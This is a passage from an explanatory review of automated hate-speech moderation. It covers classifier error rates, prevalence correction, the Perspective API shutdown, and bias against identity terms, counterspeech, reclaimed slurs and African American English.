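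However, a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, described by Calabrese and colleagues, found that wrong explanations could persuade people to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. The participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and Calabrese and colleagues note that such workers often change their minds about a post even without new information. Trained professionals may therefore resist a bad flag better than occasional moderators. Volunteers on small forums probably fall somewhere in between, but neither experiment included them or tested what happens after months of working with a tool that is usually right, when moderators have more reason to trust it.

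How a comment is displayed can affect how serious it seems to moderators. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes software that softens hateful comments before people read them. It covers the name of the targeted group with a grey block and rewrites insults in milder words, and moderators can click on either to see the original. Eighty participants acted as moderators for a fictional news site and judged 100 comments. One set of participants saw the originals, one saw comments with the targeted group's name covered, one saw milder wording, and one had the complete tool.

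People who saw softened comments rated them as less severe but were no worse at the task. Accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent in all four groups, and recall was slightly higher in the two groups that saw softened comments. People who could not see which identity group a comment named were about as accurate as the rest. This suggests that the wording was usually enough to judge these comments, although the result may not hold for reclaimed slurs, where it matters who is speaking and about whom.

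The tool was meant to protect moderators' wellbeing. Participants who used it reported no less fatigue and no better mood than the control group, but in interviews they said it gave them time to prepare for the worst comments and some protection against coming to see the opinions in them as normal. The simulated task may have been too short to show an effect that builds up over years of work. For now, the only evidence that softening text helps moderators is their own impressions. The evidence for softening images is better. Earlier studies that Park and colleagues review found that blurring images or removing their colour improved moderators' mood without making them less accurate.

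### How small forums do it

Small forums have fewer posts but also fewer people to read them. A forum with 2,000 posts a week and hate as rare as on Twitter would have about six hateful posts a week. A volunteer reading 100 posts an hour would need 20 hours to read everything, but could read the 64 highest-scoring posts in under 40 minutes and expect to find three of the six. The volunteer would have to rely on members' reports to find the others.

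Discourse has a plug-in that does something similar with Perspective API. If a draft scores above a first threshold, for which the documentation suggests 0.85, the plug-in asks the author whether they really want to post it. It checks the post again once it is on the site, and flags it for the moderators if it scores above a second threshold, set at around 0.9. The plug-in can also scan private messages, which lets moderators read the ones it flags.

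The plug-in scores toxicity rather than attacks on identity, so the moderators' queue includes swearing as well as hate. According to Discourse, the standard setting would flag an affectionate message that contains a swear word. An alternative setting, which flags only severe toxicity, would let the message through.

Perspective will close at the end of 2026, so Discourse staff recommend the company's language-model option, which they say can do everything the plug-in does. A forum could also instruct the model to leave alone any post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

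A language model that outputs only "toxic" or "positive" is less useful for triage, because it does not rank the posts it flags. Going by Tonneau and colleagues' figures, such a model would catch most of the hate, but in a long list of mostly harmless posts, and volunteers would not know which to review first. The forum can have the model output a score too, but it would need to check on its own posts that higher scores mean more hate. Results also depend on the model. One forum owner complained that Gemini Flash 2.0, an older Google model, was not good enough for their community, and another user advised switching to the current version.

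### Large platforms replace reviewers with AI

Until recently, human moderators made nearly all decisions about hate speech on X. Park and colleagues cite X's 2024 transparency report, in which automated systems alone handled 0.25 per cent of more than two million removals of hateful posts. In 2026 other large platforms moved quickly toward automated moderation.

TikTok cut its trust and safety staff for the second year running (The Straits Times, 2026, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*). In August it announced the closure of its Nashville office and 250 layoffs, which affected moderators (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). TikTok and Meta have laid off hundreds of people in Ireland and Spain as they turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*).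 Some dismissed moderators are contesting TikTok's decision (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its moderators. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against the loss of an account. Language models have already replaced about half of Meta's human reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta wants AI to handle nine in ten reviews for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

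Meta says its language models make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 per cent more violations. These are averages over many kinds of content, and Meta has given no separate figure for hate speech. The successes it listed in March involved scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. A scam often contains something that software can check, such as a false web address, whereas a hateful post may use the same words as a post condemning it.

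Tonneau and colleagues argue that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. Their audit supports this for a classifier that acts alone on every post. It does not show whether Meta's models are worse than the reviewers they replace, because a model that replaces a reviewer receives posts that have already been flagged, and Meta trained its models on its reviewers' past decisions. GPT-5.1 was given only a short general instruction, and newer models have since overtaken it.

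Even if Meta's figure holds for hate speech, it would not make a large difference to the queue of 32,000 posts. A reviewer with a 10 per cent error rate wrongly removes 3,055 posts. Making 13 per cent fewer mistakes would reduce that to about 2,660, still twice the number of hateful posts removed. Three human reviewers would do much better, as the earlier calculation shows. Asking the same model three times would probably help less, because it is likely to misread the same kind of post each time.

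Meta employees describe more errors with AI moderation. They told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and takes down posts it should leave up, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta denies that its moderation is broken or politically biased. The employees' account is anecdotal, and outside counts are hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The rise could reflect more wrongful takedowns, more people reporting them to the group, or both.

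The cuts also affect what happens after a mistake. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some of Meta's moderation teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta says users can still appeal, but one employee told the Guardian that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help, particularly with a complicated case.

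## What do researchers and the public learn from automatic tagging?

People who hope that tagging will make moderation more transparent may have any of three things in mind:

- Researchers and the public can see what people say about which groups, such as how much of a site's hate speech targets Muslims.
- Outsiders can check how evenly a moderation system treats those groups, such as whether it removes harmless comments about gay people more often than other harmless comments.
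- An author can learn why the system flagged a particular post.

Researchers can use tags to sort comments by group, auditors can use them to find the comments they need to compare, and authors can use them to see which words the software marked.

### Counting hate by target

Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, measured online hate in Singapore, where people discuss the same groups in English, Chinese and Malay. The study began with 31 million posts and comments from 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. Using a word list for eleven groups, including Muslims, LGBTQ people, migrant workers and mainland Chinese, Ferrara found 1.76 million comments that named at least one of them.

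A filter then picked out likely hate, and Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft language model, judged each remaining comment. The model was instructed not to treat neutral mentions, questions, criticism of policies or counterspeech as hate. A comment counted only if the model called it hateful under two differently worded prompts. This left 3,323 comments, about one in 530 of those that named a group. Counting mentions alone would have shown which groups people discuss, but almost nothing about hate.

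The main targets of hate differed by language. In English, they were Muslims, mainland Chinese and LGBTQ people; in Chinese, Chinese Singaporeans and mainland Chinese; and in Malay, religious groups and LGBTQ people. The accusations depended more on the target than on the language. Of the hateful comments about Christians, 63 per cent described a religious threat, while more than a third of those about migrant workers described an economic one. Ferrara suggests that a classifier built around types of accusation would transfer between languages better than one built around particular targets.

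The study also found that in 1,033 Facebook threads with both hateful and neutral comments about the groups, the hateful ones were less likely to get any reaction. Among hateful comments, those about immigrants drew more reactions than those about religious groups. Reactions include replies that object, so they don't measure approval.

The amount of hate the study found depends on the model. Ferrara tested eight models on 211 difficult comments, and their recall ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Phi-4 did much better on a random sample of 89 comments, with precision of 0.91 and recall of 1.00. Ferrara therefore gives more weight to the comparisons than to the totals, and repeated the analysis with a second model, Qwen2.5. These precautions are sensible, but some apparent differences between languages could still come from the labelling, because Qwen2.5 agreed with human labels much better on English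 (kappa 0.68) than on Chinese (0.40).

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) tracked the targets of hate speech over time in *X under Musk's leadership*. They collected English posts from January 2022 to June 2023 that contained slurs, and kept those that Perspective API scored as toxic and not sexually explicit. In hand checks of 100 posts, 44 were clearly harmful before this filtering and 91 after. The table shows estimated weekly averages before and after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

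| Posts containing | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| A homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| A transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |

Ordinary posts increased by only 8 per cent. Hate speech had started to rise just before the purchase, so Hickey and colleagues do not attribute its increase to any particular policy.

The rise in homophobic posts was less certain than the other results. It was no longer statistically significant when the team filtered with Perspective's identity-attack score instead of its toxicity score and left out reposts. The remaining false positives were mostly counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and pornographic posts, often by trans sex workers. Errors like these can inflate the count for one group more than for another.

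Starting from slurs also limits which groups a study can measure. Misogynist and antisemitic slurs were too rare in this collection to analyse. But when Tonneau and colleagues had people label random samples of tweets, gender was the second most common target, after race, ethnicity or national origin. If most hate against women contains no slurs, a study that looks for slurs will miss much of it.

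### Correcting the count for errors

Even a fairly accurate classifier can greatly overstate how much hate speech there is. The size of the error depends on the classifier's recall and its specificity, the share of harmless texts it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments, of which 300 (0.3 per cent, about the rate on Twitter) are hateful. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would flag 270 of the hateful comments and 1 per cent of the 99,700 harmless ones (997). The forum would report 1,267 hateful comments, or 1.27 per cent, more than four times the true rate.

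The same calculation in general form is:

measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging it gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). For the forum, the numerator is 0.01267 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.00267 and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89. Dividing them gives 0.003, the correct rate of 0.3 per cent.

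The correction works only if the forum knows its classifier's specificity very precisely. The next table shows what the forum would conclude from the same 1,267 flags if it got specificity or recall slightly wrong.

| Specificity the forum assumes | Recall the forum assumes | Estimated share of hateful comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 (correct) | 0.90 (correct) | 0.30% |
| 0.992 | 0.90 | 0.52% |
| 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.08% |
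| 0.985 | 0.90 | −0.26%, which is impossible |
| 0.990 | 0.80 | 0.34% |

An error of 0.002 in specificity changes the corrected rate by about three-quarters, but an error of 0.10 in recall barely changes it. Specificity matters more because it applies to 99,700 harmless comments, while recall applies to only 300 hateful ones. Suppose the forum estimates specificity by having people check 1,000 harmless comments. The usual margin of error would be about 0.006 either way, so the corrected rate could be anything from below zero to about 1 per cent. Narrowing the margin to 0.002 would require checking about 9,500 comments.

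*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules.

Their system gives risky and widely viewed posts a higher chance of entering the daily sample, then gives those posts less weight in the estimate to compensate. A language model labels the sample, and the company checks its labels against the majority vote of three people. As a rule of thumb, the team corrects the estimate for labelling errors once the false-positive rate reaches 10% of the measured rate. On the forum above, the false-positive rate is nearly 80% of the measured rate. Since false positives inflate estimates of rare violations, the team also treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has relabelled the same posts and experts have checked those that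 most affect the estimate.

A correction can also go out of date when the comments change. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, show that the result then depends on what the researcher assumes has stayed the same. Suppose a month later the forum's classifier flags 1.5 per cent of comments instead of 1.27. If recall and specificity have not changed, the formula gives a true rate of 0.56 per cent, nearly double the earlier one. If instead the share of hateful comments has not changed among flagged comments (about 21 per cent) or among unflagged ones, the true rate is 0.35 per cent. The forum can't tell from the flags alone which assumption is right, so it would need to label some new comments by hand.

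In 2022, Wu and Resnick applied their approach to comments on news topics. They paid people to label comments from August 2021, used the labels to interpret Perspective's scores, and estimated that 12.9 per cent of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4 per cent on Twitter and 7.8 per cent on Reddit. Toxic comments are far more common than hateful ones, so a small error in specificity distorts these estimates less than it would estimates of hateful comments.

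### Comparing one group with another

A classifier may also have different error rates for different groups, and applying the same correction to every group then produces false differences in their estimated rates of hateful comments. In the next example, 0.3 per cent of the comments about each group are hateful, and the researcher assumes a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 for every group.

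| | Actual recall | Actual specificity | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments about group A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.27% | 0.30% |
| Comments about group B | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| Comments about group C | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.26% | 1.42% |

Group B appears to receive a third less hate than group A only because the classifier misses more of the hate against group B. The same could happen to women, since some models miss hate against them more often. Group C appears to receive nearly five times as much hate as group A because the classifier flags twice as many harmless comments about group C.

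Real tools vary in this way. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested hate speech classifiers on texts written by language models. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. Counting its flags would give 595 hateful texts, nearly seven times the number it correctly identified. Recall can also differ between types of hate against one group. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) used language models to sort Facebook and Telegram posts into 26 categories of antisemitism, and in seven of them recall ranged from 0.59 to 0.79. Such differences are unlikely to explain a sharp overall increase after the attacks of 7 October 2023, but they could explain a small gap between two categories.

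Newer language models are still biased by the group a comment is about. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who had rated the same comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The study used a statistical method that separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater gives hateful ratings. Compared with people, the models gave hateful ratings more or less readily depending on the group. Scores calculated from the models' ratings still put comments in nearly the same order as scores from human ratings (a correlation of 0.92), so the models are more reliable for ranking comments than for counting how many exceed a given level of hatefulness.

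The remedy is to measure recall and specificity separately for each group, which takes a lot of labelling. If 0.3 per cent of the comments about a group are hateful, people would have to read about 33,000 randomly chosen comments to find 100 hateful ones. Sampling high-scoring comments more heavily and then reweighting the results, as Pinterest does, reduces this work. Small groups will still have the least reliable figures because fewer comments mention them.

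### Checking whether moderation is even-handed

Suppose a forum removes 4 per cent of the 10,000 comments that mention Muslims, or 400 comments, but only 1 per cent of the rest. If 380 of the 400 were hateful, the forum was mostly enforcing its rules against anti-Muslim abuse. If only 50 were, it removed 350 harmless comments. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs identity labels to find the comments that mention Muslims and human judgements of which ones are hateful. Without identity labels, a forum may still treat groups unequally, but nobody can measure the difference.

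Jigsaw used about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites, in a public contest on the data-science competition site Kaggle. People labelled the comments for toxicity and, in part of the collection, for the identities they mentioned, such as female, gay, Muslim or Black. The collection is public, so anyone can run a classifier on it and calculate, for each identity, what share of the harmless comments it flags and what share of the toxic ones it misses.

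The identity labels in Civil Comments cover harmless mentions of a group as well as attacks on it, so an auditor can check the comments most at risk of being wrongly flagged. However, raters judged the comments for toxicity, so the auditor can't use them to tell whether a classifier applies a hate speech rule evenly.

A forum also needs to check its own comments, since its members may write very differently from readers of news sites. Automatic tagging makes this practical because the software finds the comments that mention each group and people judge only a sample. The forum should use a tagger that detects any mention of a group, friendly or hostile, because one trained on attacks, like that of Carvallo and colleagues, may miss the friendly mentions that an audit most needs.

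Tags also describe a comment's subject, not its author. A gay member who writes about football gets no identity tag, and neither does someone whose dialect the classifier mistakes for abuse. Hartmann and colleagues report in their review of research on Perspective that the tool flagged African-American English disproportionately, which can happen in comments that name no group. Measuring this bias requires information about dialects or authors, but a database of members' identities could do serious harm if it leaked.

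### Telling an author why

A score alone gives a flagged commenter little to respond to. People who received Coral's early warning could learn only that their comment might be toxic. If the software also labeled the target and marked the words, a commenter could see that it had classified "gay people are disgusting" as an attack on gay people. Someone who had quoted the phrase to condemn it could then explain the quotation in an appeal.

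Highlighting only the identity word in a notice could be worse than giving no reason. Someone who wrote "I am gay" and saw "gay" highlighted would reasonably conclude that the forum objects to the word. If one model highlights identity words and another makes the decision, the notice might also be inaccurate, since the highlighted words may not be what raised the score. A useful notice would name the rule, the supposed target and the words the forum considers an attack, and say whether a person checked them. In the Snapchat experiment, explanations of this kind made moderators slightly faster, but the experiment did not test whether the people who wrote the posts understood them or won more appeals.

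### What happened to the public's measuring tool

For most of the past decade, researchers who wanted to measure abuse without building their own classifier could use Perspective API. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, after working with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. It returned a score in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and Jigsaw (2021) announced that the API was processing 500 million requests a day.

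Hartmann and colleagues sorted the 241 papers in their review by how they used Perspective:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Studying online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |
| Critiques | 18 |

Jigsaw retrained its Perspective model from time to time, which made sense because slang and slurs change, but it did not number the versions and said it could not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Perspective had scored the collection by September 2020, and the team used it to rescore the same texts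 in February 2023.

About 10,000 openings were relabelled from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 were relabelled the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49 per cent in toxic openings, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46 per cent. A researcher comparing scores from 2020 with scores from 2023 could have concluded that toxicity had fallen by nearly half, even though the text was identical.

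The changes also affected comparisons between language models. When the team rescored the toxicity results in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old and covered 37 models, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model joins a benchmark. If those scores have changed, the older results need rescoring too. The same precaution would work for a study that tracks hate against a group from month to month.

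Perspective also influenced what language models learned. Developers used it to score training text and left out what it flagged, a practice that Google and DeepMind have reported. Because Perspective often flagged harmless writing by and about LGBTQ people, as well as African-American English and reclaimed slurs, this filter removed a disproportionate amount of such text. Developers often used Perspective to test the finished models too. A model that had learned little about how gay people write could still score well, because the test had the same bias as the filter.

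Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons for closing Perspective on 31 December 2026: AI has advanced, and there is now less demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore texts with Perspective to check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, so that researchers can compare new tools with it. The release contains scores and record numbers but not the texts.

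### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own the next tool of this kind, and they set ten requirements for it.

| Requirement | What a successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and fix a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what it measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying |
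| Contextuality | Take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before, and report when this information is missing |
| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
| Multilinguality | Test every language separately and publish the results |
| Independence | Be open-source, free of control by any one company, and separate from the systems it evaluates |
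| Transparency | Open its model, training data and labelling instructions to outside auditors |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous independent audits, and publish the findings and the changes made in response |
| Sustainability | Have several funders, so that it survives if one withdraws |

Many of these requirements respond to problems with Perspective. Researchers could measure its biases, for example, but not explain them. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data or all the instructions they followed, so outsiders could not find out whether the labellers, their instructions or the choice of texts caused such gaps.

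According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets the requirements for both reproducibility and validity. OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed set of categories, and the company can change the model behind it. Open models such as Llama Guard let each user define abuse, so two studies may use the same model to measure different things. Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing an open model, saving the exact version, and publishing their prompt and definition. Ferrara's study used open models, so other researchers can run the same ones years from now.

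Some of the other requirements are harder to meet. Contextuality and transparency both require collecting more personal data about authors, targets and labellers, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. They do not estimate what the tool would cost, but they cite a precedent for keeping such a tool running. In 2022, Meta handed Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

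Researchers who measure hate by target would also need a successor to report recall and specificity for each targeted group. The list requires separate results for each language but does not explicitly require them for each group. Without those figures, researchers could cite the exact version of the tool and still be unable to tell whether one group receives more hate than another or the classifier only makes it look that way.

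## Why do classifiers mistake talk about identity for hate?

Most of these mistakes have one of three causes. Many classifiers were trained on comments in which words such as "gay" appeared mostly in abuse, so the word alone raises the score. Other comments look hateful unless the reader knows who wrote them, to whom, and in reply to what, and a classifier usually receives only the text. Members of the insulted group also disagree about how to label some comments, especially those with reclaimed slurs. Better training examples help with the learned associations, but they cannot supply the missing context or settle disagreements about labels.

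### Learning from abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), researchers at Jigsaw, explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* why their early model rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. The model was a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. People had labelled each comment as toxic or not. Other harmless sentences about identity were also affected. Slides from a Jigsaw talk at Data Council, a technology conference, list a score of 0.82 for an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today, and 0.46 for a plain definition of a Muslim.

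The cause was that identity words appeared disproportionately often in toxic training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In the team's test sample, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If that rate holds throughout, about 2.9 of every 1,000 comments are toxic and contain "gay", while five contain the word, so about 58 per cent of comments containing "gay" are toxic. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a similar figure from a direct count, with 57.4 per cent of 868 such comments toxic. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for other words.

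| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Suppose a very simple model scores each word by the share of training comments containing it that are toxic, and gives each comment the score of its highest-scoring word. If 40 of 50 training comments with "gay" are toxic, the word scores 0.8, and so does "I am a gay man". If 150 harmless comments containing "gay" are added to the training data, 40 of 200 are toxic, and the word's score falls to 0.2. The model can still catch "Gay people are disgusting", because "disgusting" has a high score.

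Jigsaw's network was more sophisticated than this and could take neighbouring words into account. But its training data contained so few harmless comments about gay people that treating the word "gay" as toxic rarely produced an error, so training did little to make the network distinguish harmless uses from toxic ones. Carvallo and colleagues' tagger had the same problem years later.

The repair followed the same logic as the 150 extra comments. For each identity word that appeared too often in toxic comments, the team added harmless text until the share of toxic examples matched the share in the whole collection. The original problem was a shortage of harmless comments with these words, so the team used sentences from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless. People checked 1,000 of these sentences and found that 99.5 per cent were. The team also balanced the examples separately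 at each length, because toxic comments tend to be short. A network that sees "gay" in short toxic comments and long harmless articles could learn that only short texts with the word are toxic.

They added 4,620 texts in all, less than 4 per cent of the original collection. To test the result, they wrote sentence templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...", and filled the gaps with about 50 identity words to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. This is an identity-swap test on a large scale. For each word *t* they calculated the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that the model flagged, and added up the distances from the overall rate:

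false positive gap = sum over all words of |FPR − FPR for word *t*|

The gap is zero if the model wrongly flags every group's harmless sentences equally often. Adding the new texts reduced it from 74.13 to 52.94. In a control model that received 4,620 randomly chosen pieces of Wikipedia text instead, the gap rose slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the content of the new texts, not the amount. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The chance that the model would score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was 0.960 before and 0.959 after.

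Jigsaw's follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which used this kind of balancing. The bias against words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" was smaller in the sixth version, but most of it remained. The method also requires someone to list the words in advance, so it doesn't help groups left off the list.

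Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased model from an unfair outcome, because the same bias can have different effects depending on how a site uses the scores. If a site removes every comment above a threshold, a model that gives comments containing the word "gay" scores that are too high makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If the site holds all comments until a moderator has read them, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments about gay life appear sooner than others. If moderators publish a whole batch at once, the bias may not affect authors.

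Newer language models have learned from far more text than the 2017 model, including ordinary writing about every group, but some of their errors still vary with the group. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, replies that argued against hate speech. It mislabelled as hateful 12.2 per cent of the replies defending Jewish people, 4.8 per cent of those defending Muslims, and none of those defending disabled people. The replies differed in more than the group they defended, so some of the variation may come from how severe the quoted insults were.

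### Quoting an insult to answer it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Counterspeech depends on this distinction. One reply in Gligorić and colleagues' test material repeats a whole insult in order to challenge it, beginning, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes".

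The team used several systems to classify hateful statements, and the replies experts had paired with them, as hate speech or not. A good system would flag every statement and none of the replies.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, identity-attack score | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective API, toxicity score | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
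| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The language models made fewer errors of both kinds than Perspective did, though the test was small, with margins of error of five to eight percentage points on the wrongly flagged replies. The team also asked the language models whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 got this wrong for 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech. Among replies to hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of those it had misjudged in this way and 4.5 per cent of the others. Confusing use with mention was therefore associated with wrong flags, but it did not account for all of them.

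Quotation marks did not help GPT-4 classify replies to hate speech correctly. It wrongly flagged 28.6 per cent of the replies that contained them, against 7.2 per cent of those without. These percentages fit two errors in seven texts and six in 83, so there are too few texts to be sure of the difference. Replies to misinformation showed the same pattern. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language because the marks distance them from it.

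In counterspeech, the comment itself usually shows the writer's attitude, through words such as "the charge that". GPT-4 could use this evidence when its instructions explained the difference between quoting hate and expressing it, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It then wrongly flagged only 1.6 per cent of replies, and its detection of real hate fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 per cent. Gligorić and colleagues warn, however, that people can exploit this leniency by presenting abuse as a quotation or a rebuttal.

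Older tools could also miss the evidence simply because they never received it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation does not mention. A member who quotes a long hateful passage before answering it could therefore get a score for the quotation alone. Perspective also receives no information about the sender, the target or the conversation, so the same sentence gets the same score in every context.

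### Who is speaking

A comment containing a reclaimed slur often lacks the evidence needed to tell whether it is hateful. A gay man greeting his friends and a stranger taunting them might type the same words. HateCheck's test sentences include pairs that share a slur but differ in meaning. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reproduces some of them, including one in which "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful and "We fought hard for queer rights" is not.

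HateCheck tested four classifiers in 2021, including two commercial services, on harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. These are easy cases, since the rest of the sentence settles the meaning, yet the classifiers were right about only 18 to 40 per cent of them. They were almost perfect on harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Sabadin and colleagues think this is because the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing and very little friendly use of slurs. If so, the classifiers fail more because of the associations they learned than because they lack context, and more examples of friendly use would help.

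They also argue that wrong flags and missed hate have the same cause, which is that classifiers judge how a message looks instead of what it does. A system that reacts to slurs will flag a friendly greeting that contains one and pass a polite sentence saying that some families do not belong in the neighbourhood. If they are right, a forum that only raises its threshold for flagging to protect the greeting will leave more polite hostility online. This is a plausible account of older classifiers, but their paper does not test whether a system built to judge what messages do would perform better.

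Real posts can be much harder to classify than HateCheck's pairs. A post that says only "look at these" followed by a slur and a heart could be affectionate or mocking. A moderator could check the thread and the author's profile. A classifier could also be given the thread, but giving it the author's identity would require a database of members' identities, which could leak, as mentioned earlier.

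### Dialect

Writers can also trigger a classifier without naming any group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) show this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* for African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use, though not all of them and not always. In their examples, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent, although both sentences are harmless and mean the same thing to speakers of the dialect.

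The team studied two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, trained a classifier on each collection, and compared the errors. The table shows how often each classifier applied its "offensive" or "abusive" label to tweets that people had not labelled that way.

| Training collection and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
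|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifiers also mistook problem tweets for harmless ones more often in white-aligned English. With the larger collection, they labelled 30.5 per cent of the problem tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, but only 4.2 per cent of those in African American English.

Overall accuracy hid all this. On the smaller collection, the classifier was right about 94.3 per cent of the tweets in African American English and 87.5 per cent of the others, so it seemed to serve Black writers better. But if it wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of the African American English tweets that were not labelled offensive, and its errors on the dialect totalled only 5.7 per cent, then at most about one in eight tweets in the dialect lacked the "offensive" label. The collection came from a Twitter search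 for terms in a database of hate speech vocabulary, which would bring in many tweets with reclaimed slurs. A classifier that called nearly everything in the dialect offensive would score well on such a collection and badly on Black users' ordinary conversation.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter collections, as reported in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found the problem in a newer technology, the reward models that score a language model's answers during its training. On average, these agreed with human preferences four percentage points less often for African American Language than for mainstream white English. The study did not measure moderation, but this gap could influence how the resulting language models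 treat the dialect.

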